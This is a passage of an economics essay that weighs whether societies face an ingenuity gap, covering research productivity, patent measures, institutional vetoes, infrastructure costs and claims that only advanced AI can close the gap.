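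Protecting the ozone layer took much less time. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040.

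Natural disasters kill roughly a tenth as many people each year as they did in the 1920s, although the world's population has quadrupled. The clearest case is Bangladesh, where a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in 1970. Cyclone Sidr, also very powerful, killed about 3,400 in 2007, after the country had built shelters and trained volunteers to carry warnings from village to village.

These cases show that people can solve large problems. They are weaker evidence that solutions keep up with problems in general, because a list of failures would be just as easy to compile. Finding out whether the supply of ideas is slowing requires measuring it.

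### Growth per researcher

Economists usually approach the measurement through an identity:

*growth = research productivity × research effort*

Growth is the yearly percentage rise in output that extra labour and capital don't explain, which Solow attributed to technology. Research effort is the number of researchers. Research productivity is growth divided by research effort, so it is calculated rather than observed directly. If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, and a generation later it takes 2,000 to produce the same growth, research productivity has halved.

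In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues applied the identity to the United States. They estimated research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the pay of college-educated men. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

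A national total can mislead because an economy that keeps adding products may spread its researchers across them. The number working on each product may then not rise at all, and research on each could be as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied particular technologies. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers kept up that pace for decades, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

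| Field and period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only, 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection, 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up about 1.7-fold |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
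| Breast cancer, clinical trials, 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |

Every case except cotton shows a decline, but its size depends heavily on which research is counted as relevant. For chips, the decline ranges from a factor of 8 to a factor of 26 across the industry, and exceeds 340 for Intel alone. For corn, the factor drops from 52 to 12 when pesticide and herbicide research is included. The decline is also not always steady. Each clinical trial on cancer was associated with more years of life saved in the mid-1980s than in 1975, and with far fewer by 2006. New drugs per researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then roughly doubled by 2014, but were still at a fifth of their 1970 level.

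The definition of an idea also matters. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises output by a fixed percentage. A breeder who adds one bushel to a field that yields 50 raises its output by 2 percent, but one who adds a bushel to a field that yields 150 raises its output by only 0.67 percent. By this measure the second breeder is a third as productive, though both added the same amount of food. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

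This finding is more compatible with the optimists' view than the headline suggests. Bloom and colleagues show that sustaining growth has taken more and more research effort, but for most of the period Americans supplied that effort and growth continued. An ingenuity gap depends on how much ingenuity a society delivers, and that can hold steady even as each unit takes more effort to produce. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, similarly argues that harder-to-find ideas do not by themselves imply stagnation. The difficulty comes when people can no longer supply the additional effort.

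### The arithmetic of fifty years

If the past rate of decline continues, the United States will have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing as fast as it does now. After fifty years, in 2076, it would need about 14 times its present effort. If one worker in a hundred does research today, 14 in a hundred would have to do it then, unless the workforce grew.

The sum assumes that growth continues, which is part of what makes research harder. Bloom and colleagues write the relationship as

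*growth = α × S × A*<sup>*−β*</sup>

where *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, α is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. Their estimate of β for the whole economy is 3.4. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, growth would slow, discoveries would accumulate more slowly, and research would get harder more slowly too. With β at 3 and growth starting at 1 percent a year, growth would be about 0.4 percent after 50 years. That is a serious slowdown, but much milder than a fourteenfold fall.

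Until now, countries have found the extra researchers through population growth, longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. The last two can't continue forever, because the share of people who go to university or work in research can't exceed 100 percent. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights an estimate that such temporary changes account for 1.7 percentage points of the American economy's 2 percent annual growth since the 1950s.

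The world's population will probably also stop growing this century. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the probability at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* gives the expected peak as 10.3 billion, in the mid-2080s. Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population* reports that 64 countries and territories had passed their peaks by 2026. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think the world's fertility is probably already below replacement and find that the fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. Many economists hoped to find the next generation of researchers in those countries.

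Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens to income if population shrinks for good. (He is the Jones of the Bloom study.) In his model everyone has some chance of producing an idea, so fewer people produce fewer ideas. If population falls by 1 percent a year and productivity is growing by 1 percent at the start, income per person approaches a ceiling:

*y\* = y₀ × (1 + g/γη)*<sup>*γ/λ*</sup>

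Here *y₀* is today's income, *g* is today's growth rate and η is the rate of population decline. The parameter γ, about 1/3, combines the benefits of scale with the growing difficulty of research, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. With no duplication, λ is 1 and the ceiling is 4 to the power of 1/3, or about 1.6 times today's income. With λ at 3/4, the ceiling is about 1.9 times today's income. Incomes would therefore rise by 60 to 90 percent and then stop growing, while the population kept shrinking. If ideas did not get harder to find, the same population decline would leave people 170 percent richer.

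This is the strongest economic argument for artificial researchers. Human researchers take more than twenty years to raise and train, and people are having fewer children. Computing power grows much faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective computing power increases about tenfold a year. At that rate, once AI systems match human researchers, the number that can be run at a given cost could rise 18-fold in little more than a year. Chip makers took 43 years to increase their number of researchers that much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies an equation like the one above to AI researchers, with β at 2.4 and an allowance for duplicated work. It calculates that if their effective number grows fivefold a year, a decade would produce roughly as much technological progress as 300 years at the usual rate.

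These projections assume that research effort limits growth. Jones (2026) is more cautious in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where he compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In his view, growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the slow steps. Another alternative to artificial researchers is to bring more people into research. Jones has asked how many gifted people never became researchers because they grew up poor in China or India, or because they were women. Finding such people would raise research effort for decades, even as the population shrank.

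Any shortage of ideas would also develop slowly. In Jones's model, technology takes 85 to 133 years to cover half the distance to its ceiling, and the UN doesn't expect the world's population to start falling for another six decades. Artificial researchers therefore look valuable in the long run, but there is little reason to hurry to build them.

### Why discoveries might take more work

Another economist, Benjamin Jones, offered an explanation in 2009 that he called the burden of knowledge. New researchers have to learn what earlier ones discovered before they can add to it. As knowledge grows, they must study for longer or learn a narrower subject and depend on colleagues for the rest. Bloom and colleagues cite his evidence that inventors are now older when they first patent and work in larger teams. If this burden is the main obstacle, AI could help even without making discoveries itself.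 *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) suggests that AI could make existing knowledge easier to navigate and let small teams do work that used to need large ones.

The 2010 patent study by Tainter, Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo offers similar evidence. They found that patents per inventor in the United States fell by more than a fifth between 1974 and 2005, as the number of inventors on each patent rose. Tainter reads this as diminishing returns to innovation itself. But when teams grow, patents per inventor fall automatically unless each inventor joins more teams. The measure also leaves out researchers who never patented anything, so it is better evidence that invention has become a group activity than that research as a whole produces less.

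A more famous finding concerns the kind of ideas researchers produce. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive, meaning less likely to replace the work that came before them. Their index works through citations. When biologists cite Watson and Crick's paper on DNA without citing the research it drew on, that suggests the paper made the older research obsolete. For any paper,

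*disruptiveness = (a − b) / (a + b + c)*

where *a* counts later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* counts those that cite both, and *c* counts those that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1. The average fell by more than 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by more than 78 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010.

The score is misleading when a database has lost a paper's reference list. No later paper can then appear to cite those references, so *b* and *c* are both zero and the paper scores the maximum of 1. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that such gaps are more common in older records and account for the decline. The standard patent data have a similar defect because they omit citations to patents granted before 1976. A patent from 1980 drew mostly on inventions older than that, so it appears to build on little earlier work.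 Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder found that much of the decline in patents' scores disappears when they restore the missing citations. Park and his colleagues reply that their result holds after they adjust for missing references.

More studies of the same kind don't necessarily strengthen the evidence for a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, includes an earlier paper by Funk and Jason Owen-Smith that found a decline across 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005. That period begins just after the gap in the data, so the same error could affect that paper's result.

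A measure that doesn't use citations gives a more mixed picture. ITIF's *Mega Firms Are More Crucial Than Ever for Innovation* (2023) summarises a study of novel patents, those that combine two classes of technology for the first time. Their share of US patent applications fell from 12 percent in 1980 to 3 percent in 2007, then recovered to 6 percent. We would not expect this recovery if a law of nature made ideas ever harder to find.

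### Counting the ideas themselves

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so they miss good ideas that nobody uses. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds that farmers don't buy, perhaps because they haven't heard of them or because switching is risky. Yields would stall, and an economist who looked only at yields would wrongly conclude that the breeders had become less productive.

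In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked US patents to census records of private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021. They measured separately how much research money it takes to get a patent and how much growth comes with one. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Citations from later patents also rose per dollar, as did breakthrough patents, which differ in wording from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the computer and internet boom, then fell, but still ended above their initial level.

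Earlier researchers may have missed the rise because they relied on companies listed on the stock market. Patents per dollar did fall among those firms, but invention has moved elsewhere. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent by the 2010s, as software, wholesale and professional-services firms gained share.

Fort and colleagues also measured how a firm's patenting changes when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent got about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, it got almost 5 percent more. Returns within a firm still diminish, since patents rise by less than spending, but they diminish less than they used to.

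The second step, from patents to growth, has held up too. In the late 1970s, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster increased their sales per worker 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. The weakness in growth comes from its other drivers. Between 2007 and 2012 the sales of patenting firms fell by 6 percent, with patents adding an estimated 2 points and falling employment and other causes subtracting an estimated 8.

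Those other causes are less clear. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now learn less from one another's inventions, perhaps because the largest have become better at keeping rivals out. They also note that American firms increasingly design products at home and make them abroad, so some of the benefit never appears in their US sales. Asterisk blames markets, citing research that finds less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones, though it acknowledges that nobody knows why.

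### What patents leave out

A patent shows that an examiner judged an invention to be new and that somebody thought it worth the fees, but not that anyone uses it. Firms keep some of their best ideas secret, and they file some patents mainly to obstruct competitors. Legal changes can also raise the count without any increase in invention, as when American courts made software and business methods easier to patent in the 1990s. Fort and colleagues guard against some of this by looking at citations and breakthroughs and by allowing for changes that affect all firms in a period. Even so, 2 of their 18 tests show patenting in decline once they control for research inputs, and one of the two uses research spending, the most familiar measure.

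The two studies can also both be right if a typical patent now adds a smaller percentage to output. Fort and colleagues find a steady link between growth in a firm's *stock* of patents and growth in its sales. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 more to increase its stock by a tenth, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100 more, so a single patent could contribute less than before even though the link holds. However, they also report that the national stock of patents has grown faster over the period, though with large swings. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* finds at least five measures of research productivity in the literature and notes that they do not move together, so some of the disagreement is over what "research productivity" means.

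Still, which reading is right matters a great deal for AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right about the cause, any gap would lie in producing ideas, and adding researchers, human or artificial, would address it directly. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* contrasts this with the case where Fort and colleagues are right, in which any gap would lie between an invention and its use. (Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works at the Economic Innovation Group.) A million artificial inventors could then produce many patents without raising incomes much, unless they also worked out how to get inventions adopted.

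There is strong evidence that growth takes more research than it used to. The evidence that researchers are running out of ideas is less strong, because studies that try to measure ideas more directly disagree with each other, and the largest finds no general decline. All of this evidence concerns only new technical ideas. Patent data, for example, would not record a village copying its neighbour's irrigation rota, the smallpox campaign's plan for finding outbreaks, or the Montreal Protocol.

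## The argument that the shortage lies in institutions

Some economists, political scientists and former officials conclude that societies mostly have the technical ideas they need but lack institutions that can adopt them. Many remedies for serious problems are decades old and still unused. Economists have long known how a crowded city can make housing cheaper, and Istanbul builds subways for about a tenth of what New York pays. Homer-Dixon would still call this an ingenuity gap, because he counts an idea as supplied only once people put it into practice, but more inventions would do little to close it.

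### Why small groups beat large ones

Mancur Olson, on whom Homer-Dixon relied for the idea of social friction, explained why a society can fail to adopt a reform that would benefit most of its members. Suppose an import quota on sugar earns 1,000 growers an extra $1 million a year each and costs 300 million consumers $5 each. The country loses $500 million a year overall, but the quota will probably survive. Each grower has good reason to help pay for a lobbyist, while a consumer would save only $5 a year if the quota ended, and would save it even if other people did the campaigning.

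Larger groups need an extra incentive to hold them together. Econlib's profile of Olson gives his example of the Illinois Farm Bureau, which attracted farmers by selling them cheap car insurance and lobbied for farm subsidies on the side.

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson argued that such groups accumulate in any society that stays stable, and that each one slows growth a little. Steel makers win limits on imported steel, then tyre makers notice and ask for limits on imported tyres. If he was right, countries should grow quickly after an upheaval destroys their lobbies. He pointed to West Germany and Japan after 1945, and to Japan after 1868, when the Meiji restoration removed the shogun and Western governments made Japan keep its tariffs at or below 5 percent.

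The post-war cases are weaker evidence for Olson's theory than they look. Germany and Japan had lost factories but still had plenty of engineers and skilled workers, so most theories of growth would predict a fast recovery. Sweden also grew well after the war, even though its lobbies were intact. Olson replied that Sweden's groups were unusually broad. Almost all unionised manual workers belonged to one organisation, so its members would have borne much of the damage from any policy that enriched one trade at the expense of the rest. This reply makes the theory harder to test, but it also implies that a country can reduce the harm by broadening its interest groups, even without a military defeat.

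Homer-Dixon also argued that politicians will take on an institutional reform only if their personal reward is close to the benefit to society, and that narrow interest groups can keep the reward too low by making the reform damaging to whoever proposes it.

### Vetoes and patches

Objectors win more often in some countries than in others. In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama attributes much of the difference to how many people can block a decision. He calls the American system a *vetocracy*, meaning that its checks and balances make it extremely hard for an electoral majority to reach a decision. In Britain, Treasury officials draw up the budget on the cabinet's instructions, and the House of Commons usually votes on it within a week or two. In the United States, the budget spends months in congressional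 committees, whose members demand changes in return for their support.

A project that needs many approvals can easily fail even when each approval is likely. If ten bodies must approve a project, and each independently approves nine times out of ten, the project survives about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). With twenty bodies, it survives about 12 percent of the time. In the 1970s the Port of Oakland, in California, planned to dredge its harbour for larger container ships. Many federal and state agencies had to approve, opponents challenged one plan after another in court, and the final plan did not emerge until 1994.

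Fukuyama also describes a vicious circle. When an agency performs badly, Congress and the public distrust it, so Congress writes more detailed rules for it. The rules leave officials less room for judgement, and the agency performs worse.

In *Kludgeocracy* (2012), the political scientist Steven Teles argues that vetoes seldom stop legislation altogether. He compares them to toll booths, where a legislator lets a bill through in return for a favour. Often the favour is to leave an existing programme alone, so Congress adds new programmes on top of old ones instead of replacing them. The title comes from "kludge", a programmers' word for a clumsy patch on an old system. American schools, for example, receive federal money through dozens of small grants, each with its own rules and defenders. When Teles wrote, Americans were spending 6.1 billion hours a year on tax filing. Tainter also describes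 solutions piling up, but Teles blames the bargaining more than the problems.

### Agencies that cannot deliver

Even a good law achieves nothing until an agency carries it out. In *Recoding America* (2023), Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, describes how agencies struggle to do this. California's online application for food assistance had more than 200 questions because officials kept adding ones that some rule seemed to require. At the state's unemployment office, which had a huge backlog of claims in 2020, an employee of 17 years called himself the new guy because he was still learning how the rules and computer systems fitted together. Her main complaint is that legislators and lawyers hand down requirements to programmers who have no authority to simplify them. Code for America, the organisation she founded, built a version of the food application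 that most people could finish in about ten minutes.

Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's *Abundance* (2025) similarly argues that laws American liberals passed in the 1970s to stop governments and companies from building recklessly now obstruct the homes, railways and power lines that today's liberals want. California's voters approved a high-speed railway in 2008, when planners expected it to open in 2020 and cost about $33 billion. Cost estimates have since exceeded $100 billion, and the railway has yet to carry a passenger.

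### Housing as a known remedy

Housing faces all of these obstacles at once. When many people want to live in a city whose rules stop builders from adding homes, rents rise until enough people live elsewhere. The remedy is to allow apartments where the rules now allow only houses. This needs no new technology, and economists tend to support it even when they disagree about most other policies.

The potential gains are large, though uncertain. The Transit Costs Project (2023), a research group that compares what countries pay for urban rail, cites two estimates of what the United States would gain from building more homes in its most expensive cities. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti estimated a gain of 13.5 percent of GDP, though economists have since disputed their calculations. Devin Bunten estimated 1.4 percent, assuming that the transport network would stay as it is and get more crowded.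 Even the smaller gain would be more than $400 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion.

The example of a builder who wants to replace two houses with 30 apartments shows why cities don't capture these gains. The zoning code forbids apartments, so she asks for an exception, and the planning board holds a hearing. Neighbours come to object because they expect noise, scarcer parking and perhaps lower house prices. The future tenants don't come, because they don't yet know they will live there, and many of them vote in another town. Katherine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer read the minutes of such meetings around Boston and found that only about 15 percent of the people who commented on proposed housing supported it. Even if the board approves the exception, an opponent can still sue over the environmental review. The builder pays interest throughout the delay, so she shrinks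 the building to 12 apartments or drops the project.

Some of the objections are reasonable, because the neighbours have to live with the noise. But at a hearing of this kind, their losses are counted and the tenants' gains are mostly ignored.

These obstacles are not permanent. In 2025 California exempted most new urban housing from its environmental review law and voted to allow taller buildings near major transit stops. Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, went further in 2016 and allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land. Permits for new homes roughly doubled within five years. The economist Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy estimated that, six years after the reform, rents for three-bedroom homes were more than a quarter lower than they would otherwise have been. His estimate relies on other New Zealand cities to show what would have happened without the reform, and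 some economists doubt that the reform caused the whole building boom.

### Measuring state capacity

American failures alone can't show whether governments in general are getting worse. Social scientists study that question under the term "state capacity", which means a government's ability to carry out its decisions.

The simplest measure of a government's ability is the share of national income it collects in tax, because collecting tax takes good records, trained officials and some public consent. But that share also depends on how much a government chooses to collect. Fukuyama notes that the United States collects a smaller share than most rich countries, and American voters' dislike of taxes is at least as likely to be the reason as weak tax collection.

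Another approach is to ask people how well a government works. The World Bank does this by combining 35 sets of expert ratings and surveys of households and firms. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. One of the Bank's six indicators, government effectiveness, covers the quality of public services, the civil service and policymaking, and whether people find the government's decisions credible. Scores range from 0, for an imaginary country with the lowest marks from every source, to 100, for one with the highest. The method gives more weight to sources that appear more precise. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that perceptions can reflect ideology, expectations or recent events.

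Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, treat capacity as a quantity that nobody can observe directly but that leaves traces in many statistics. In simplified form, they assume that for each statistic

*indicator = a + b × capacity + error*

where *a* is a constant and *b* measures how closely the indicator follows capacity. Their model then estimates the level of capacity that best fits all the indicators together. Hanson and Sigman's *The State Capacity Dataset* lists the 21 they chose, which cover a government's power to raise revenue, keep order and administer. This makes the index less vulnerable to a single misleading statistic. Unfortunately it is also out of date. In July 2026 Our World in Data (2026) still showed the series, which covers 177 countries from 1960, ending in 2015.

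The World Bank's figures are newer and do not show a general decline. The world average for government effectiveness rose until about 2016, by more than the margin of error, and seems to have slipped a little after 2020. Between 2004 and 2024, scores improved in 65.3 percent of economies. Most of these changes were too small to be certain, and on a typical indicator only about 7 percent of economies clearly improved. But only 0.5 percent clearly became less effective. Clear declines were more common in the rule of law, at about 8 percent of economies, and in citizens' voice and government accountability, at about 12 percent.

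A separate rating, the Chandler Good Government Index, gives a similar result. *Global Governance Hits High, But Fiscal Red Flags Signal Deeper Trouble* (Davis, 2026) reports that the index's 2026 edition shows the broadest yearly improvement across 133 countries since the index began in 2021, along with weakening public finances.

Rising capacity makes it hard to argue that governments everywhere are losing the ability to act, although the gap could still be widening, since problems may be growing faster than capacity. These ratings are too coarse to show whether a rich country has become bad at something in particular, such as building. Construction costs are more useful for that.

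### What a mile of highway costs

American interstate highways make a good test because a mile built in 1985 did much the same job as one built in 1960, and planners had settled most of the routes before large-scale construction began. In *Infrastructure Costs*, Brooks and Liscow (2021) divided each state's spending on new interstates by the miles it opened. In 2016 dollars, a mile cost $8.5 million in 1958–63 and about $25 million by the mid-1980s. Officials in the 1950s had expected to finish the network in 13 years, but it took more than 40.

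Brooks and Liscow find that slopes, water, population density and fixed differences between states together explain none of the increase, so states had not simply left the hardest miles until last. Wages and the price of materials hardly changed either. But states chose to build different roads. After 1970 the share of miles with an elevated section was 28 percent higher, routes had more bends, and builders started to put up noise walls, which had barely existed before.

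Rising incomes and house prices account statistically for about half of the increase, and a rise in land-use lawsuits for about a quarter, though the two explanations may overlap. Income was not clearly related to cost before 1970 but was strongly related to it afterwards. Brooks and Liscow therefore suspect that costs were raised by what they call "citizen voice", the laws, court rulings and social movements that made it much easier for residents to challenge the government's plans. They describe this evidence as suggestive.

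The higher costs of building roads are not all waste. In the 1950s and 1960s, highway departments built roads through many poor and black neighbourhoods, whose residents had little power to object. Routing a road around a neighbourhood costs more than building straight through it, but is often worth the price. A reform that removed every veto would bring back some of the harms of that earlier period.

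Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe (2024), in *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?*, raise a different doubt. They found that the price of a new lane mile at least doubled between 1994 and 2008, and that union labour, environmentally sensitive land and a shift towards cities did not explain the rise. Yet the yearly cost of providing the network, per mile driven, fell by about half. Most of that cost is the return that the money tied up in the road could have earned elsewhere. A lane mile worth $10 million costs $500,000 a year when the interest rate is 5 percent. If its value doubles but the rate falls to 2 percent, it costs $400,000 a year, and that cost may be spread over more drivers. Taxpayers benefited, but the saving is not evidence that builders became more efficient. The yearly cost would have fallen further if construction prices had stayed level, and would have risen steeply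 if interest rates had not fallen.

### What a mile of subway costs

Comparisons between countries are more striking because engineers everywhere can buy much the same tunnelling machines. Streetsblog NYC's *Vision Zero Cities* (2025) puts the cost of the first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway at $2.5 billion a mile. Two years after that phase opened, Istanbul had 13 projects under construction at an average of $224 million a mile, adjusted for inflation and local prices.

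The Transit Costs Project has collected data on more than 900 projects in 59 countries. The United States is the sixth most expensive, and this ranking understates how expensive it is to build there, because only 37 percent of its new track runs in tunnels, which cost far more than track at ground level. The five countries above it put more than 65 percent of their new track in tunnels. The project also compared the first phase of the Second Avenue Subway with a typical low-cost line, using detailed figures from Italy, Sweden and Istanbul, and found several sources of extra cost that multiply one another.

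| Source of extra cost in New York | Multiplies total cost by |
|---|---|
| Oversized stations | 2.06 |
| Custom-made systems and station fittings | 1.35 |
| Labour, mainly overstaffing | 1.5 |
| Contracting practices | 1.85 |
| Design, planning and management | 1.2 |

Together these make New York's line a little over nine times as expensive. Since every factor is uncertain, the Transit Costs Project gives a range of 8 to 12. At 96th Street, contractors dug a hole 2.6 times as long as the platform, while in the low-cost cases the holes were only 3 to 20 percent longer than the platforms. Higher pay explains at most a quarter of the difference in labour costs. Some of the money moved between public bodies. A presentation by the project includes a $15 million payment to the city's parks department for the use of a playground during construction.

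Construction costs are high across most of the English-speaking world. New York was already unusually expensive in the 1930s, London became so between the 1970s and the 1990s, and Hong Kong, Canada and Singapore soon followed. Spain, Italy, Sweden, Turkey and South Korea build cheaply. Several of these are rich democracies, so neither wealth nor democracy can be the main cause. The project puts much of the blame on agencies that hand planning and risk to private firms and no longer employ enough experts to supervise them. Together with the World Bank's scores, this looks more like a failure at certain tasks in certain countries than a general decline in state capacity.

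### Raising capacity without AI

Governments can also improve quickly. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and nearly all of the next eleven months went on testing, manufacturing and approval. Operation Warp Speed, launched by the American government that May, shortened this stage by paying for companies to overlap steps they normally take one after another. It backed several vaccines, ordering doses and financing production before anyone knew which would work. Americans began to receive authorised vaccines in December. The previous record for developing a vaccine, set by one for mumps, was about four years.

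The programme is only partial evidence for the institutional view, since decades of laboratory research had made such a fast design possible. It also worked less well at the last step, giving people the vaccine. Officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but states had administered fewer than 3 million doses by then.

An Indian reform is less famous but easier to assess, because researchers tested it in an experiment. The state of Andhra Pradesh paid villagers to work on public projects, but some of the money went missing before it reached them. The state then introduced payment cards that identified people by their fingerprints. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, got the cards. In 2016 they reported that the cards sped up payments and reduced the amount that went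 missing by about two-fifths.

Elinor Ostrom studied people who managed without much help from the state. In the early 1970s, fishers in the Turkish town of Alanya were fighting over the best places to fish. After about ten years of trial and error, members of the local cooperative settled on a rota. Each September they draw lots for named fishing spots, and every day each boat moves to the next spot, so everyone gets a turn at the best places. Enforcement takes almost no effort, because a fisher who finds someone else in a good spot on his day will object at once.

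Ostrom tells this story in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which also covers Spanish irrigation systems and Swiss mountain pastures that have survived for centuries. The lasting arrangements had clear boundaries, rules that users could change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. She reported failures as well, including two other Turkish fisheries.

### Slow, rare and hard to copy

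People who look to AI to close the gap can accept all of this and reply that such reforms are too rare to rely on. It took a pandemic to bring about Operation Warp Speed, and about a hundred fishers at Alanya took ten years to work out their rota. Olson himself thought only a large shock, such as a war or revolution, could stop interest groups from accumulating. Fukuyama doubts that the United States will get better at making collective decisions without a systemic crisis.

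Successful reforms also often work less well when copied elsewhere. When the Indian state of Jharkhand began to check fingerprints before handing out subsidised food, the researchers who had studied Andhra Pradesh found that the checks alone did not reduce theft, but did cut benefits by about 10 percent for people who had not yet registered an identity number. Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews have described how governments copy the outward form of foreign institutions, such as the charter of an anti-corruption agency, without gaining the ability to make them work. At the pace of improvement they measured, some of the weakest states would need centuries to become as capable as Singapore.

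The Transit Costs Project offers a more hopeful view, that New York could match Italian costs without large changes to the law. The city hasn't done so yet, and the second phase of the Second Avenue Subway has a budget of roughly $7 billion for less than two miles.

Global problems are harder still, because there is no world government to reform. A country that suffers 2 percent of the damage from climate change pays the whole cost of cutting its own emissions and gets 2 percent of the benefit. Governments overcame this obstacle when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. That was easier because only a few companies made the harmful chemicals, and they could sell substitutes, whereas nearly everyone burns fossil fuels. But governments can put pressure on one another. Since January 2026, companies that import goods such as steel and cement into the European Union have owed a charge for the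 carbon emitted in making them, which gives exporting countries a reason to tax carbon themselves.

### What this implies for "only"

The international comparisons count against the claim that only AI can close the gap. Istanbul built its subways and Auckland changed its zoning without advanced AI. When one government already does cheaply what another finds almost impossible, the second mainly needs to adopt the first's practices, and AI is at most one way to do that.

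Even if the remedies already exist, societies may not adopt enough of them in time unless AI changes how politics or administration works. In that narrower sense, only AI could close the gap. This is possible, and some governments are already trying AI in their offices. But it is a prediction about institutions, and AI's success at mathematics or drug design is poor evidence for it. If AI drafted an excellent zoning code, the same planning boards and councils would still have to approve it, and the same neighbours could oppose it.

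A better argument for AI is that new technology sometimes makes agreement unnecessary. Governments never agreed on a worldwide carbon tax, but the cost of solar power fell by nearly 90 percent in the decade to 2019, and many countries now build it because it is cheap. AI that produced more inventions of this kind would reduce the number of reforms a society needs. But even solar power depended partly on institutions. German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy helped bring the price down, and many solar farms still wait years for permits and grid connections. Some problems also have no technical solution, as in a city that forbids apartments, where cheaper construction does little for tenants.

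## The argument that only advanced AI can close the gap

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, expects technology to solve climate change, which agreement has failed to do. He told TIME's Billy Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that he saw no other way to solve it and did not think people would act together quickly enough. The technology he had in mind included new kinds of energy developed with AI. He said he thought "we need the cavalry today" and would be very worried about society if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming.

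Hassabis came close to the necessity claim, that people will not solve some grave problems in time without advanced AI. But he did not rule out other technology, or AI systems built for a single task. He also did not conclude that companies should hurry. He said researchers don't yet know enough to quantify the risk of losing control of AI. He wants countries to agree on standards for building it, although he doubts they can agree on climate in time.

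### Other statements by AI leaders

Elon Musk, whose companies make AI and robots, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that only AI and robots could solve the American national debt, and that the country would otherwise go bankrupt. He had already tried cutting spending in 2025, when he led the government cost-cutting drive DOGE. He found it extremely hard to stop even payments he considered obviously fraudulent, because the recipients came up with sympathetic reasons to keep the money.

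The arithmetic of debt allows more than one way out. Debt stops growing relative to the economy when

*(growth − interest rate) × debt = primary deficit*

where growth is the yearly rise in national income in dollars, debt and the deficit are shares of national income, and the primary deficit is what the government borrows before paying interest. Quartz, reporting the same claim by Musk on another podcast, gives the debt as $38 trillion, or about 127 percent of national income. If the primary deficit is 3 percent, growth has to exceed the interest rate by about 2.4 percentage points. AI might achieve that. But if growth only matched the interest rate, tax rises and spending cuts worth 3 percent of national income would also be enough, and Canada made a larger correction in the 1990s. Musk also expects AI to make prices fall, which would work against him, because the government owes a fixed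 number of dollars. His claim is really that American politicians will never close the deficit, and one failed cost-cutting drive is thin evidence for that.

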